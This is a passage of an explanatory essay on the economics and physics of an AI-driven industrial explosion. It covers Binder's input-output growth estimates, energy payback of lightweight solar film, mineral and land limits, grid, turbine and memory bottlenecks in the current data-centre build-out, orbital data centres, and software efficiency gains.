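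The other method compares the price of a robot with the value of its work. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and produces twice as much per hour does work worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. But the robots also need new factories. Companies now spread the cost of a factory over about ten years, and if the number of factories had to double every year, the factory cost per robot would be about ten times as high. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would do the design and planning cheaply. Both methods rely on today's prices, which would change a great deal if demand for machines rose sharply.

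Growth could then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If that takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on. Nine doublings would take just over five years and infinitely many would take six, so something has to stop this hyperbolic growth too.

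Because rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, they consider days or weeks a reasonable limit on the doubling time of machines. They also suggest that robots would be doubling in less than a day before the Earth ran out of room for them. That suggestion depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Getting from a year to a day takes about 8.5 halvings of the doubling time. If each halving takes two doublings of the robot population, today's roughly five million industrial robots would become about 660 billion, and at one kilowatt each they would draw 660 TW. If each halving takes three doublings, the robots would draw more than 200,000 TW, which exceeds all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so they would have to become much smaller first.

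### Growth rates from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used figures for 398 American industries instead of a single ratio for all of manufacturing in his four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

The figures come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium, for example, shows how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of metal. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) recounts that in 1945 he projected America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables are for 2017.

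To find the fastest possible growth, Binder assumes that machines do all the work and that none of the output goes to consumers. Each industry's output then has only three uses:

x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output, and A, D and K are tables of numbers. A·x is what industries use up in production, D·x replaces worn-out equipment, and g·K·x is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate such an economy can sustain. At that rate, all industries grow in fixed proportions to one another.

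A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works. It has 200 identical machines. Fifty are in factories, where each builds two machines a year, and 150 are in power plants, where each supplies two units of energy a year. Building a machine takes three units of energy, so the factories build 100 machines a year and use all 300 units. If a quarter of the new machines go to factories and the rest to power plants, both industries grow at a rate of 100/200, or 0.5 a year. In general,

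g = 1 / (1/m + e/s)

where m is the number of machines that each factory machine builds in a year, e is the energy needed to build one, and s is the energy that each power-plant machine supplies in a year. Because new machines go to work at once, growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by g.

| Change to the made-up economy | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
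|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Factories work twice as fast | 0.57 | 15 months |
| Power plants supply twice as much | 0.80 | 10 months |
| Energy is free | 2.00 | 4 months |
| A tenth of all machines wear out each year | 0.40 | 21 months |

Faster factories help little because three-quarters of the machines are in power plants. Better power plants help much more.

### Doubling in about a year

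For the real economy, Binder starts with free labour and then adds costs one at a time. The table gives his growth rates for two schedules, one in which factories run day and night, as in wartime, but stop for maintenance, and another in which they never stop. He expects an automated economy to fall between the two.

| Costs, added one at a time | Rate, wartime schedule | Doubling time | Rate, no stops | Doubling time |
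|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Mining twice as costly | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Building and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

The present economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to run them. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%. Data for other rich countries give similar growth rates.

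Replacing workers with robots costs little in this model. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The cost of computing is much less certain, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy still doubles in 18 months on the wartime schedule, not counting the other costs. Binder, replying to readers as djbinder, accepts that computing could slow growth considerably if it cost a thousand times as much, though he expects that it would soon become cheaper.

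Delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose an economy would grow at a rate r if new equipment started work at once, but it has to wait τ years. Its actual growth rate g is then

g = r · e^(−g·τ)

With a six-month delay, raising r from 1 to 10 raises growth only from 0.70 to 2.7 a year. So making every machine ten times as productive makes the economy grow less than four times as fast. Tesla built its first Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

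Oil is the resource most likely to run short. People have already extracted roughly half of all recoverable oil, and by Binder's estimate, building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. The table's mining row is also meant to cover the move away from fossil fuels, but it is too optimistic about that. Binder's calculation for an all-electric economy, before delays, gives 0.45 a year with solar power and 0.50 with nuclear, well below the 0.70 in the table. With delays added, an economy without fossil fuels would take nearly two years to double even if people consumed nothing beyond what production requires. Binder says much the same in the later essay.

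Metals slow growth less, because mining them takes up a small part of the economy. Copper is the most difficult metal to supply. Mined ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that it would be down to about 0.15% by the time the economy was ten times its present size. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them might take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. But aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, can replace copper in most electrical equipment, although motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier.

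The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raises the estimated growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, without assuming any new inventions. An automated firm needs no offices, canteens or payroll departments. It can also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

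Binder also finds that older production methods would speed up growth. The American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's if its labour had been free. Since then companies have replaced workers with expensive machinery, which saves wages but requires more equipment per tonne of steel. If robots make labour cheap, an old steelworks that needs many workers may allow faster growth than a modern one. This part of the estimate is less reliable than the first, because few products from 1947 are directly comparable with today's.

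### Turning the economy towards machines

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy has far too few machine factories. If 190 of the made-up economy's 200 machines are in power plants and only ten are in factories, the factories can build just 20 machines in the first year. The fastest plan is to send every new machine to the factories for the first 11 months, during which the energy supply doesn't grow. The energy supply first doubles after about 28 months, then every 17 months.

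Binder simulated the same adjustment for the United States with 71 industries, keeping people's consumption at its present level and reinvesting all the extra output. In the simulation, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes little of them relative to what fast growth requires. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already large and expanding it takes a lot of equipment.

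| Energy output compared with today | Years, present working hours | Years, wartime schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out construction delays. If those delays average half a year and half of all output goes to consumers, energy output on the wartime schedule doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. By then there would be tens of millions of robots.

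The simulation is a best case in one respect, since it assumes a planner who knows exactly which industries to expand and in what order. Real investors would bid against one another for machine tools and sometimes build the wrong things. But in a simpler version of the model, starting with far less investment delays growth by only about seven years. Output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into automated industry and in about 12 years if they put in 0.1%, and growth afterwards is just as fast.

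### Energy payback time

Energy can limit growth even when there is plenty of fuel or sunlight, because building a power system takes energy too. Its energy payback time is the time it needs to produce as much energy as people spent on building it. A power-plant machine in the made-up economy takes three units of energy to build and supplies two a year, so its payback time is a year and a half. The maximum growth rate of any economy that depends on such a system is

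g ≤ 1 / payback time

In this case the limit is 0.67 a year. The actual rate was 0.5, because a quarter of the energy went into building machines for the factories.

Binder did a similar calculation for every industry in the American tables. He calculated how long an industry's equipment takes to produce as much of the industry's product as is needed to rebuild that equipment, counting the whole supply chain. He assumed full automation, a wartime schedule and no offices or other equipment for human staff.

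| Industry | Payback with present energy sources | Payback if all power is solar |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With present energy sources, the whole economy could grow at a rate of up to 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. If all its power came from today's solar panels, the maximum would be 0.48 a year, doubling in 17 months. Even if energy were free, growth could reach only about 1.5 a year, because the economy would still have to make machine tools, steel and other equipment.

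### A solar farm made of plastic film

Most of the material in today's solar panels keeps them working outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, that durability wastes energy. Binder therefore designed a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams, including the staples.

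Sunlight at a good site averages about 200 watts per square metre, counting nights. The panel turns a quarter of that into electricity and loses a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. Making a square metre of panel takes 4.1 million joules, and the panel generates that much energy in about 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

A power system also needs storage and transmission, so Binder adds batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and back, and aluminium power lines that carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres. The whole system has a payback time of 10.4 days. Cables, converters and power lines account for almost two-thirds of that time, and the panels for about a sixth.

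The factories take energy to build as well. If they ran for decades, the energy that went into each one would be negligible beside everything it produced. When growth is fast, most factories are only weeks old and have produced little. Binder finds that this adds 154·g days to the payback time, where g is the growth rate per day, so

g · (10.4 + 154·g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, so the system doubles in 13 days. Including the time it takes to make materials and build factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. For other arrangements of storage and power lines, it is 9 to 23 days.

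The design uses a kind of perovskite panel that is not yet in mass production. Researchers have tested its battery catalyst for only a few hundred hours, but the design needs it to last a year. Binder also relied on an AI model, Claude, for many of his estimates of factory size and construction time. But even if both numbers in the equation were ten times as high, the system could still double in under 12 weeks.

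Even so, the whole economy would not double every two weeks. Perfect solar power would remove only the energy limit, and an economy that still made machines by present methods would grow at a rate of 1.5 a year, doubling every five and a half months. Binder finds that energy need not slow growth, but to reach a doubling time of weeks, engineers would have to redesign nearly everything else that industry makes. An engineer commenting on the series suggests making the machines smaller, since most industrial processes run about five times faster at a fifth of the size. The engineer estimates that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks and then build full-sized equipment.

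### Materials and land

The film is so thin that all but a few of its materials are plentiful. The table compares the amounts Binder's system needs with known reserves, and the last column gives the ratio.

| Element | Tonnes needed for 1,000 TW | Known reserves (tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 million | 0.19 million at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 91 million | 6.3 million | 70 TW |
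| Tin | 12 million | 6 million | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 259 million | 140 million | 540 TW |
| Copper | 884 million | 980 million | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 27.5 billion | 87 billion | 3,200 TW |

Binder gives rougher limits of about 100 TW for caesium and iodine and about 1,000 TW for tin. Caesium and iodine would therefore run short after two or three doublings of the world's present energy use. Neither shortage looks permanent, since engineers could probably make panels without caesium, and seawater contains vast amounts of iodine, though extracting it costs more.

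Binder seems to underestimate how soon copper would run short. He expects a shortage only when panels cover most of the world's land, but by his own figures known reserves would run out before panels covered a fifth of it. Even the larger total of known deposits, which includes copper not yet worth mining, would last only until panels covered between a quarter and a third. Manufacturers could use more aluminium, but that would require a different design with a somewhat longer payback time.

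If panels last only a year, few need replacing while the system doubles every few weeks, because worn-out panels are a tiny share of the total. Once growth stops, all of them need replacing every year, and a 1,000 TW system would need another 12 million tonnes of tin annually unless recycling recovered nearly all of it. It would then make more sense to go back to building durable panels.

Covering all the Earth's land with the film would supply about 6,000 TW, which is 300 times present energy use and close to the earlier estimate of 7,000 TW from Do the Math. Reaching that level would take about eight doublings, or eight years for an economy that doubled every year and four months for a power system that doubled every two weeks. People want most of that land for farms, forests, homes and other uses, but a tenth of it would still supply 600 TW, or 30 times present use.

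### What could slow it down

All of these growth rates assume that machines can do every job in the supply chain. In August 2026, Binder did not think AI systems were close to this, and said he had tried and failed to automate his own work. The calculations also can't be used to predict when, or whether, full automation will happen. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of an interview with Binder by Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, Grilo (2026) comments that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, and Binder largely agrees. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology.

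Nearly complete automation might be enough to sustain fast growth for a while. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This assumes that they could all learn that task, which is doubtful if it is something like repairing chip-making equipment. In Jones and Tonetti's model of how automation has contributed to growth, output depends on the slowest steps, or "weak links", and productivity grows much more slowly if the set of automated tasks stops expanding. A 20-fold rise is only 4.3 doublings, so machines would have to learn the last tasks within a few years for fast growth to continue.

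Some products are hard to make quickly even with unlimited workers. Advanced chips have very long supply chains, and a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Binder replied to readers that chips are a small share of the equipment that industry needs, and that producers can make up for long waits by starting more chips at once. He also admitted that he had not studied the matter in detail and that a larger industry could hide a bottleneck. This is a weakness of input-output tables, which add up very different products in dollars. If the supply of an essential part can only double every three years, the number of finished machines can't double faster for long, however little the part costs, unless designers find a way to do without it. Robots and factory equipment can often use older, simpler chips, so this may restrict the most advanced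 AI more than industry as a whole.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would be like China's empty cities. In its view, consumption is limited because people have only 24 hours a day to enjoy things, and even a billionaire with a garage full of cars can drive only one at a time.

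Binder answers that an economy can grow quickly without neglecting consumers. If half of its output went to people, it would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services that people received. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double at least three times before people ran out of ordinary things to want. Growth beyond that would need some other purpose, such as an arms race or building in space, and these are less certain. Limited demand might therefore stop growth eventually, but it seems less likely to slow it before then.

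The Foundation for American Innovation also objects to the growth theory behind such forecasts. In many models, growth stays explosive only if output rises at least in proportion to machines. If output rises even slightly less, growth eventually slows. Binder's model assumes this too, since doubling every input doubles output. The assumption is reasonable for factories, because a second factory can do what the first one did. It fails for anything machines cannot make more of, such as land and rich ores, so the growth rate should fall as the economy fills the planet. The foundation expects AI to bring a large but temporary speed-up, and finds it hard to imagine the economy growing by 30% a year for long.

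Governments could slow growth deliberately or through long approval procedures. In the third part of the series, Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay, which is hardly realistic. By the formula for delays, an economy that could otherwise grow at 0.79 a year would still double in about three years if all new equipment had to wait five years. Such delays alone would therefore not prevent a takeoff. A ban or a strict quota could, but Binder thinks neither would last. If one American state banned robot factories, a neighbouring state would take the business, and if the United States held back, China might not. He also argues in the interview with Forethought that competition makes restraint unstable.

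That argument is weaker than the engineering argument. A country that allowed robot factories would still need imported chips and machine tools, and a few governments acting together could cut off the supply, at least for some years. Voters who live next to the new mines and solar farms may also care more about their surroundings than about national output. The foundation adds that present institutions could not handle growth this fast, and that it would probably mean violating property rights on a massive scale.

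The last objection is that the machines themselves have limited room to become more efficient. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, makes much the same point as Murphy and adds that the best solar panels already convert over 40% of light into electricity, so they cannot improve tenfold either. Some of Vinding's other evidence is out of date. He noted that the computing power used for the largest AI systems did not appear to have grown since 2018, but it has grown enormously since he wrote.

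The point about efficiency is correct but barely affects Binder's first result, which assumes no improvement in technology. Output doubles because there are twice as many motors, each as efficient as before. Even the solar design depends little on better efficiency. Its payback time falls from about a year to about ten days mainly because the system contains much less material. The payback times above assume that each kilogram of material takes as much energy to make as it does today, and the best present methods of making iron and aluminium already use only about twice the theoretical minimum.

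## Electricity, chips and minerals in the present AI build-out

Robots do not yet build power stations or chip factories, so AI companies have to buy electricity, turbines and memory from industries that have usually grown slowly. The build-out of the past few years shows how quickly those industries respond when their customers have plenty of money.

### Electricity use and its growth

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW) around the clock. The agency's latest outlook puts the figure for 2030 at roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The implied growth rate is

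(1,000 / 485)^(1/5) − 1 = 15.6% a year

At that rate, use doubles in just under five years. The rate is close to the 15% that Nachtrieb and Smith applied to all the world's energy. The world totals in the table come from IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* and Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
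| Data centres (terawatt-hours) | 485 | 1,000 |
| All electricity (terawatt-hours) | 28,600 | 33,600 |
| Data centres' share of electricity | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Data centres' average power | 55 GW | 114 GW |
| As a share of 20 TW | 0.3% | 0.6% |

AI accounts for most of the growth. AI data centres could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025, as much as New York State at its peak, according to *AI energy use* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. That figure is the most the sites can draw, and their average use is lower.

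Bottlenecks already seem to be slowing this growth. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects it only to triple by 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. At 50% a year it would triple in 2.7 years, so the slower growth would delay the tripling by a little over two years. Lack of money does not explain the slowdown, since the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. Yet the agency's April projection for 2030 was close to the one it had made a year earlier. Some of the money pays for computing that will start up after 2030, but the agency also says that bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely.

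### Grid connections, turbines and transformers

Developers can often put up a data centre faster than they can connect it. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, gives these typical waits:

| Item | Wait |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 2–3 years |
| Power transformer | 2–4 years (formerly 6–12 months) |
| Largest transformers | up to 5 years |
| High-voltage line or substation | 4–6 years |
| Planned expansion of a grid | 10–15 years |

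These figures are rough and come from a short news article. Kauf's (2026) presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI*, charts the delays for turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and chip packaging on a scale that runs to six years.

Grid connections are slow partly because supply and demand have to match every second. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, engineers must study how each large new user would affect the network. In some places the network changes so fast that a study is out of date before they finish it. AI data centres are also difficult to supply because their demand can swing by more than half of their full capacity within a second.

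The queues exaggerate real demand because developers often apply in several places for a single project. SemiAnalysis estimates that American utilities and grid operators have received requests for about a terawatt, more than twice the country's average electricity use. By comparison, the 93 large "AI factories" in the IEA's outlook have a planned capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). But serious projects have to wait in the same queue as speculative ones. Texas receives requests for tens of gigawatts every month and approved barely more than one gigawatt in a year, according to SemiAnalysis, as quoted by the technology news site OODA Loop.

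Money can pay for power lines, but it does little to speed up the studies and approvals. New rules might help more. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that over 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants and batteries as well as data centres, are stuck in queues worldwide. It estimates that grids could connect up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term if operators used existing lines better and offered more flexible connections.

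Turbines and transformers are made in factories, so money and time can both increase supply. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. A rich customer can buy an earlier place in the queue, but then someone else waits longer, and total supply rises only when manufacturers expand. Turbine makers expanded too much in the boom around 2000 and have been cautious since. SemiAnalysis expects no new gas plants for the American grid until 2028.

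### Chip packaging and memory

AI processors need very fast memory beside them. Manufacturers mount the two together on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this work. Packaging lines are quicker to build than chip factories, so investment can probably relieve the bottleneck in packaging within a couple of years.

The memory shortage of 2026 is harder to relieve, and it has little to do with energy. Even in a data centre with all the power it needs, AI processors can't run without high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. A gigabyte of it takes up about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The IEA reports that a shortage developed over the winter of 2025–26 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

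AI companies can increase their supply of memory for a while by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. If they already used half of the world's capacity for making memory, taking the other half would double their supply. After that, their supply could grow only as fast as manufacturers built new factories, which takes several years, or got more from the old ones. Because silicon is abundant, this constraint slows the growth of the memory supply without capping its eventual size.

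### Minerals, permits and neighbours

Copper is expensive, but data centres use little of the world's supply. A common industry estimate is that they need about 30 tonnes per megawatt of capacity. O'Sullivan reports that developers will add 120 GW of data centres by the end of the decade, which would take 3.6 million tonnes, or about 3% of what the world mines in five years. At February's price, the copper for one gigawatt costs about $400 million. Stargate, the data centre programme led by OpenAI, has a budget of $500 billion for a little over 9 GW, or about $55 billion per gigawatt, so copper is less than 1% of the cost. AI companies can therefore easily outbid other buyers, but new power lines also need a lot of copper, and a new mine often takes more than ten years to open.

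Some minor minerals are more of a risk because a few producers control them. The IEA notes that trade restrictions have already affected minerals used in advanced power electronics. China, for example, produces nearly all of the world's gallium. If its government refuses to export gallium, buyers cannot get it from China by offering more money, but other countries could produce it given a few years because it is a by-product of aluminium refining.

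Permits and local opposition are different because they may get worse with time, as people see more data centres and more of them object. American developers are building 21 large AI data centres, and Kauf reports that 19 of them are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET, the British engineering institution. Residents worry about electricity prices in particular. The IEA finds that data centres do not necessarily raise prices, and can lower them where there is spare supply, because more customers share the fixed costs of the grid. Companies can offer to pay for grid upgrades or build further from towns, but neither guarantees approval.

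### Power for the largest training runs

Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of power, so far mostly in one place. The power needed for the largest runs changes as follows:

growth in power = growth in computing / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

Suppose that each year the largest training run uses 4.5 times as much computing, chips do 40% more computing per joule, and runs last 15% longer. The power needed for the largest run then grows by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, each year.

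*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, forecasts that the power used by the largest AI training runs will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. The largest runs were using more than 100 megawatts at the time, and the largest in 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. An earlier Epoch AI analysis concluded that the computing used for training could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would take over 5 gigawatts.

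The lower end fits what companies are planning. Stargate's seven American sites should together exceed 9 GW by 2029, though only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026. The record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But a 16 GW run would need nearly twice Stargate's planned capacity, or about a third of the capacity of all 93 AI factories. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

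A company could also spread one training run over many sites, so that no single grid had to supply all the power. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and Google DeepMind has already trained models on several campuses at once. Spreading out a run eases local shortages but doesn't reduce the total power needed. Training now uses only about a third of AI's power, and the rest goes to experiments and running finished models. Epoch AI therefore considers more than 100 GW of AI capacity plausible worldwide by 2030, including over 50 GW in the United States. Going from 30 GW to 100 GW in five years would require growth of about 27% a year, close to the IEA's projection for AI-focused data centres.

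### The dispute over American power

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. Their consumption would rise from 177–192 terawatt-hours in 2024 to between 380 and 790. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the planned projects companies will build. The top of the range is nearly four-fifths of the IEA's figure for data centres worldwide, so if both were right, data centres in other countries would have to use less than they do now.

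Many people think electricity supply will hold American AI back. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest constraint on the country's computing capacity. Works in Progress reports that the Texas grid operator expects to fall short of demand in the summer of 2028, and that PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to cover its forecasts. By contrast, after touring China's AI centres, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that people there took the energy supply for granted.

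Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that this worry is overstated, and the economics support that view. A gigawatt of AI computing can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year, according to OODA Loop. Its electricity would cost under $0.9 billion at $100 per megawatt-hour, about twice a typical American wholesale price. Opening a 400-megawatt data centre six months late would cost over $2 billion in revenue, so companies would much rather pay double for power than wait.

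Data centre developers can install gas turbines or engines on the site, or use solar power. In a sunny place, where panels average a fifth of their full output, supplying one gigawatt takes about 5 GW of panels and enough batteries for 16 hours. At $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, that comes to about $8 billion, or 15% of the cost of the data centre. It also takes about 100 square kilometres of land and some backup for cloudy weeks.

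The cheapest option may be for data centers to use less power for a few hours when the grid is under strain. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could serve about 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their yearly use by 0.25%. For a gigawatt of AI computing, that cut would mean about $28 million a year in lost revenue. SemiAnalysis still expects on-site generation to be more common.

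The optimists have the better case on cost, but their solutions also take time. The IEA calculates that on-site gas plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses to be reliable, and turbines are scarce for all buyers. American developers have proposed 47 GW of such plants, but only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants by 2030, mostly in the United States. After allowing for the extra capacity, that would serve roughly 9 to 21 GW of data centres, well short of the 50 GW that Epoch AI considers plausible. The rest would have to come from the grid, solar power and flexible demand. Power shortages will therefore probably delay some American projects by a few years and make others more expensive, without stopping the build-out. China has plentiful electricity, but that doesn't guarantee it the lead,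 because American export controls restrict its supply of advanced chips.

### Shortages of equipment and shortages of energy

None of this shows that the world is short of energy. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, a finance researcher quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, attributes the shortage to local bottlenecks where companies build large data centres quickly, rather than to a global lack of electricity. Investors seem to agree. The IEA studied share prices since the release of ChatGPT and found that the value of companies making turbines and electrical equipment had become more closely tied to AI, but that AI had not raised share prices across the energy sector. It explains that AI's demand is too small to matter much to the sector.

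The AI build-out is poor evidence about the ultimate limits to growth, but much better evidence about delays. Data centres use about 0.3% of the world's energy, and a four-year wait for a power transformer doesn't show whether the economy could use a hundred times as much energy as it does today. Data centres' electricity use grew by only 17% in 2025, yet that growth and rising demand from other users were enough to stretch the wait for transformers from months to years. A takeoff that began with today's factories would therefore probably start slowly.

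It is less clear how fast the build-out could go later. Manufacturers built today's equipment factories for electricity use that grew by 2% or 3% a year, and human workers run them. The present queues are therefore little evidence of how fast the industry could grow if robots could expand it.

The IEA also estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, its effects outside data centres would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. It expects the increase to be small because most of the extra output would be in services that use little energy. That estimate is for a modest boost to the present economy, and would not hold for a takeoff based on building machines.

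### Data centres in orbit

If land, permits and grid connections limit the build-out, companies could put data centers in orbit. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is almost always in sunlight, so it needs few batteries. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that a solar panel in such an orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground.

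Cooling is harder, because a satellite can lose heat only by radiation. A surface at 60°C radiates about 700 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs at least 0.7 square kilometres of panels that radiate from both sides. Radiators like those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so a gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of them. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels with special coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the weight to 2,800 to 5,900 tonnes. Cooling would then make up only 2% to 5% of the total cost. Engineers have tested the materials in prototypes, but nobody has flown such radiators on anything like this scale.

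Launch cost matters more. Forethought thinks the idea depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket cutting the price to about $100 per kilogram or less. Launching the lighter radiators would then cost $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion per gigawatt. At $1,500 per kilogram, which is low by today's standards, it would cost $4 billion to $9 billion, before counting the solar panels and the computers. The saving on energy could not cover much of that. If a gigawatt of solar power with batteries costs about $8 billion on the ground, orbit can save at most that amount, minus the cost of the satellites' own panels. Operators would also have to protect the chips from radiation and manage without repair crews.

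SemiAnalysis concludes that orbital data centres make sense only if demand far exceeds what companies can supply on Earth, and if radiators, solar arrays and launches all become much cheaper. But Forethought quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as claiming that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

Orbital data centre projects are at an early stage. Google plans to launch prototypes in 2027, and a startup called Starcloud has filed plans for 80,000 satellites after raising $34 million, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. The article also reports that data centres on the ground are still cheaper, and that the head of computing at xAI, Musk's AI company, has bet that 1% of the world's computing will be in orbit by 2028. Even 1% of the AI capacity that existed at the end of 2025 would need 300 megawatts, about 3,000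 times the power supply of the International Space Station. The satellites would need the same processors and memory as data centres on the ground, and Forethought suggests that by the time launches are cheap enough, the supply of chips may be the tighter limit.

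## Whether AI can improve faster without more energy

Data centres in orbit would give AI more energy. Developers can also get more from the energy they already have by writing software that needs less computing for the same result or by using chips that need less energy for the same computing. Software can spread much faster than hardware, because a company can install a better program on all its chips within days, while a power transformer takes years to arrive.

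### Software, chips and power

The amount of useful work that AI systems can do each second is

AI work = work per operation × operations per joule × power

Better software gets more useful work from each operation (a single addition or multiplication), and better chips perform more operations per joule. Adding more chips of the same kind takes more power.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of 3.2 each year, after removing the effect of better hardware. Combining this with three estimates for training gives a factor of 2.5 a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5 a year, for training small models, to 10 a year, for the whole process of building a model.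 After three years, the lowest rate would make software about three times as efficient and the highest a thousand times.

Leading AI chips do about 40% more computing per joule each year, according to Epoch AI's data, but companies have to buy new chips to benefit. The total capacity of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so most of that growth has needed more power. Sandberg's *Energy requirements of the singularity* describes an earlier period when the world's computing capacity grew by 58% a year and computing per joule by about 56%, so computers' total energy use hardly changed.

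### The software feedback loop

Once AI systems can do AI research, better software can speed up its own development without new chips or more power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which then find further improvements. This is the loop in Kremer's model, with AI systems in place of a growing population.

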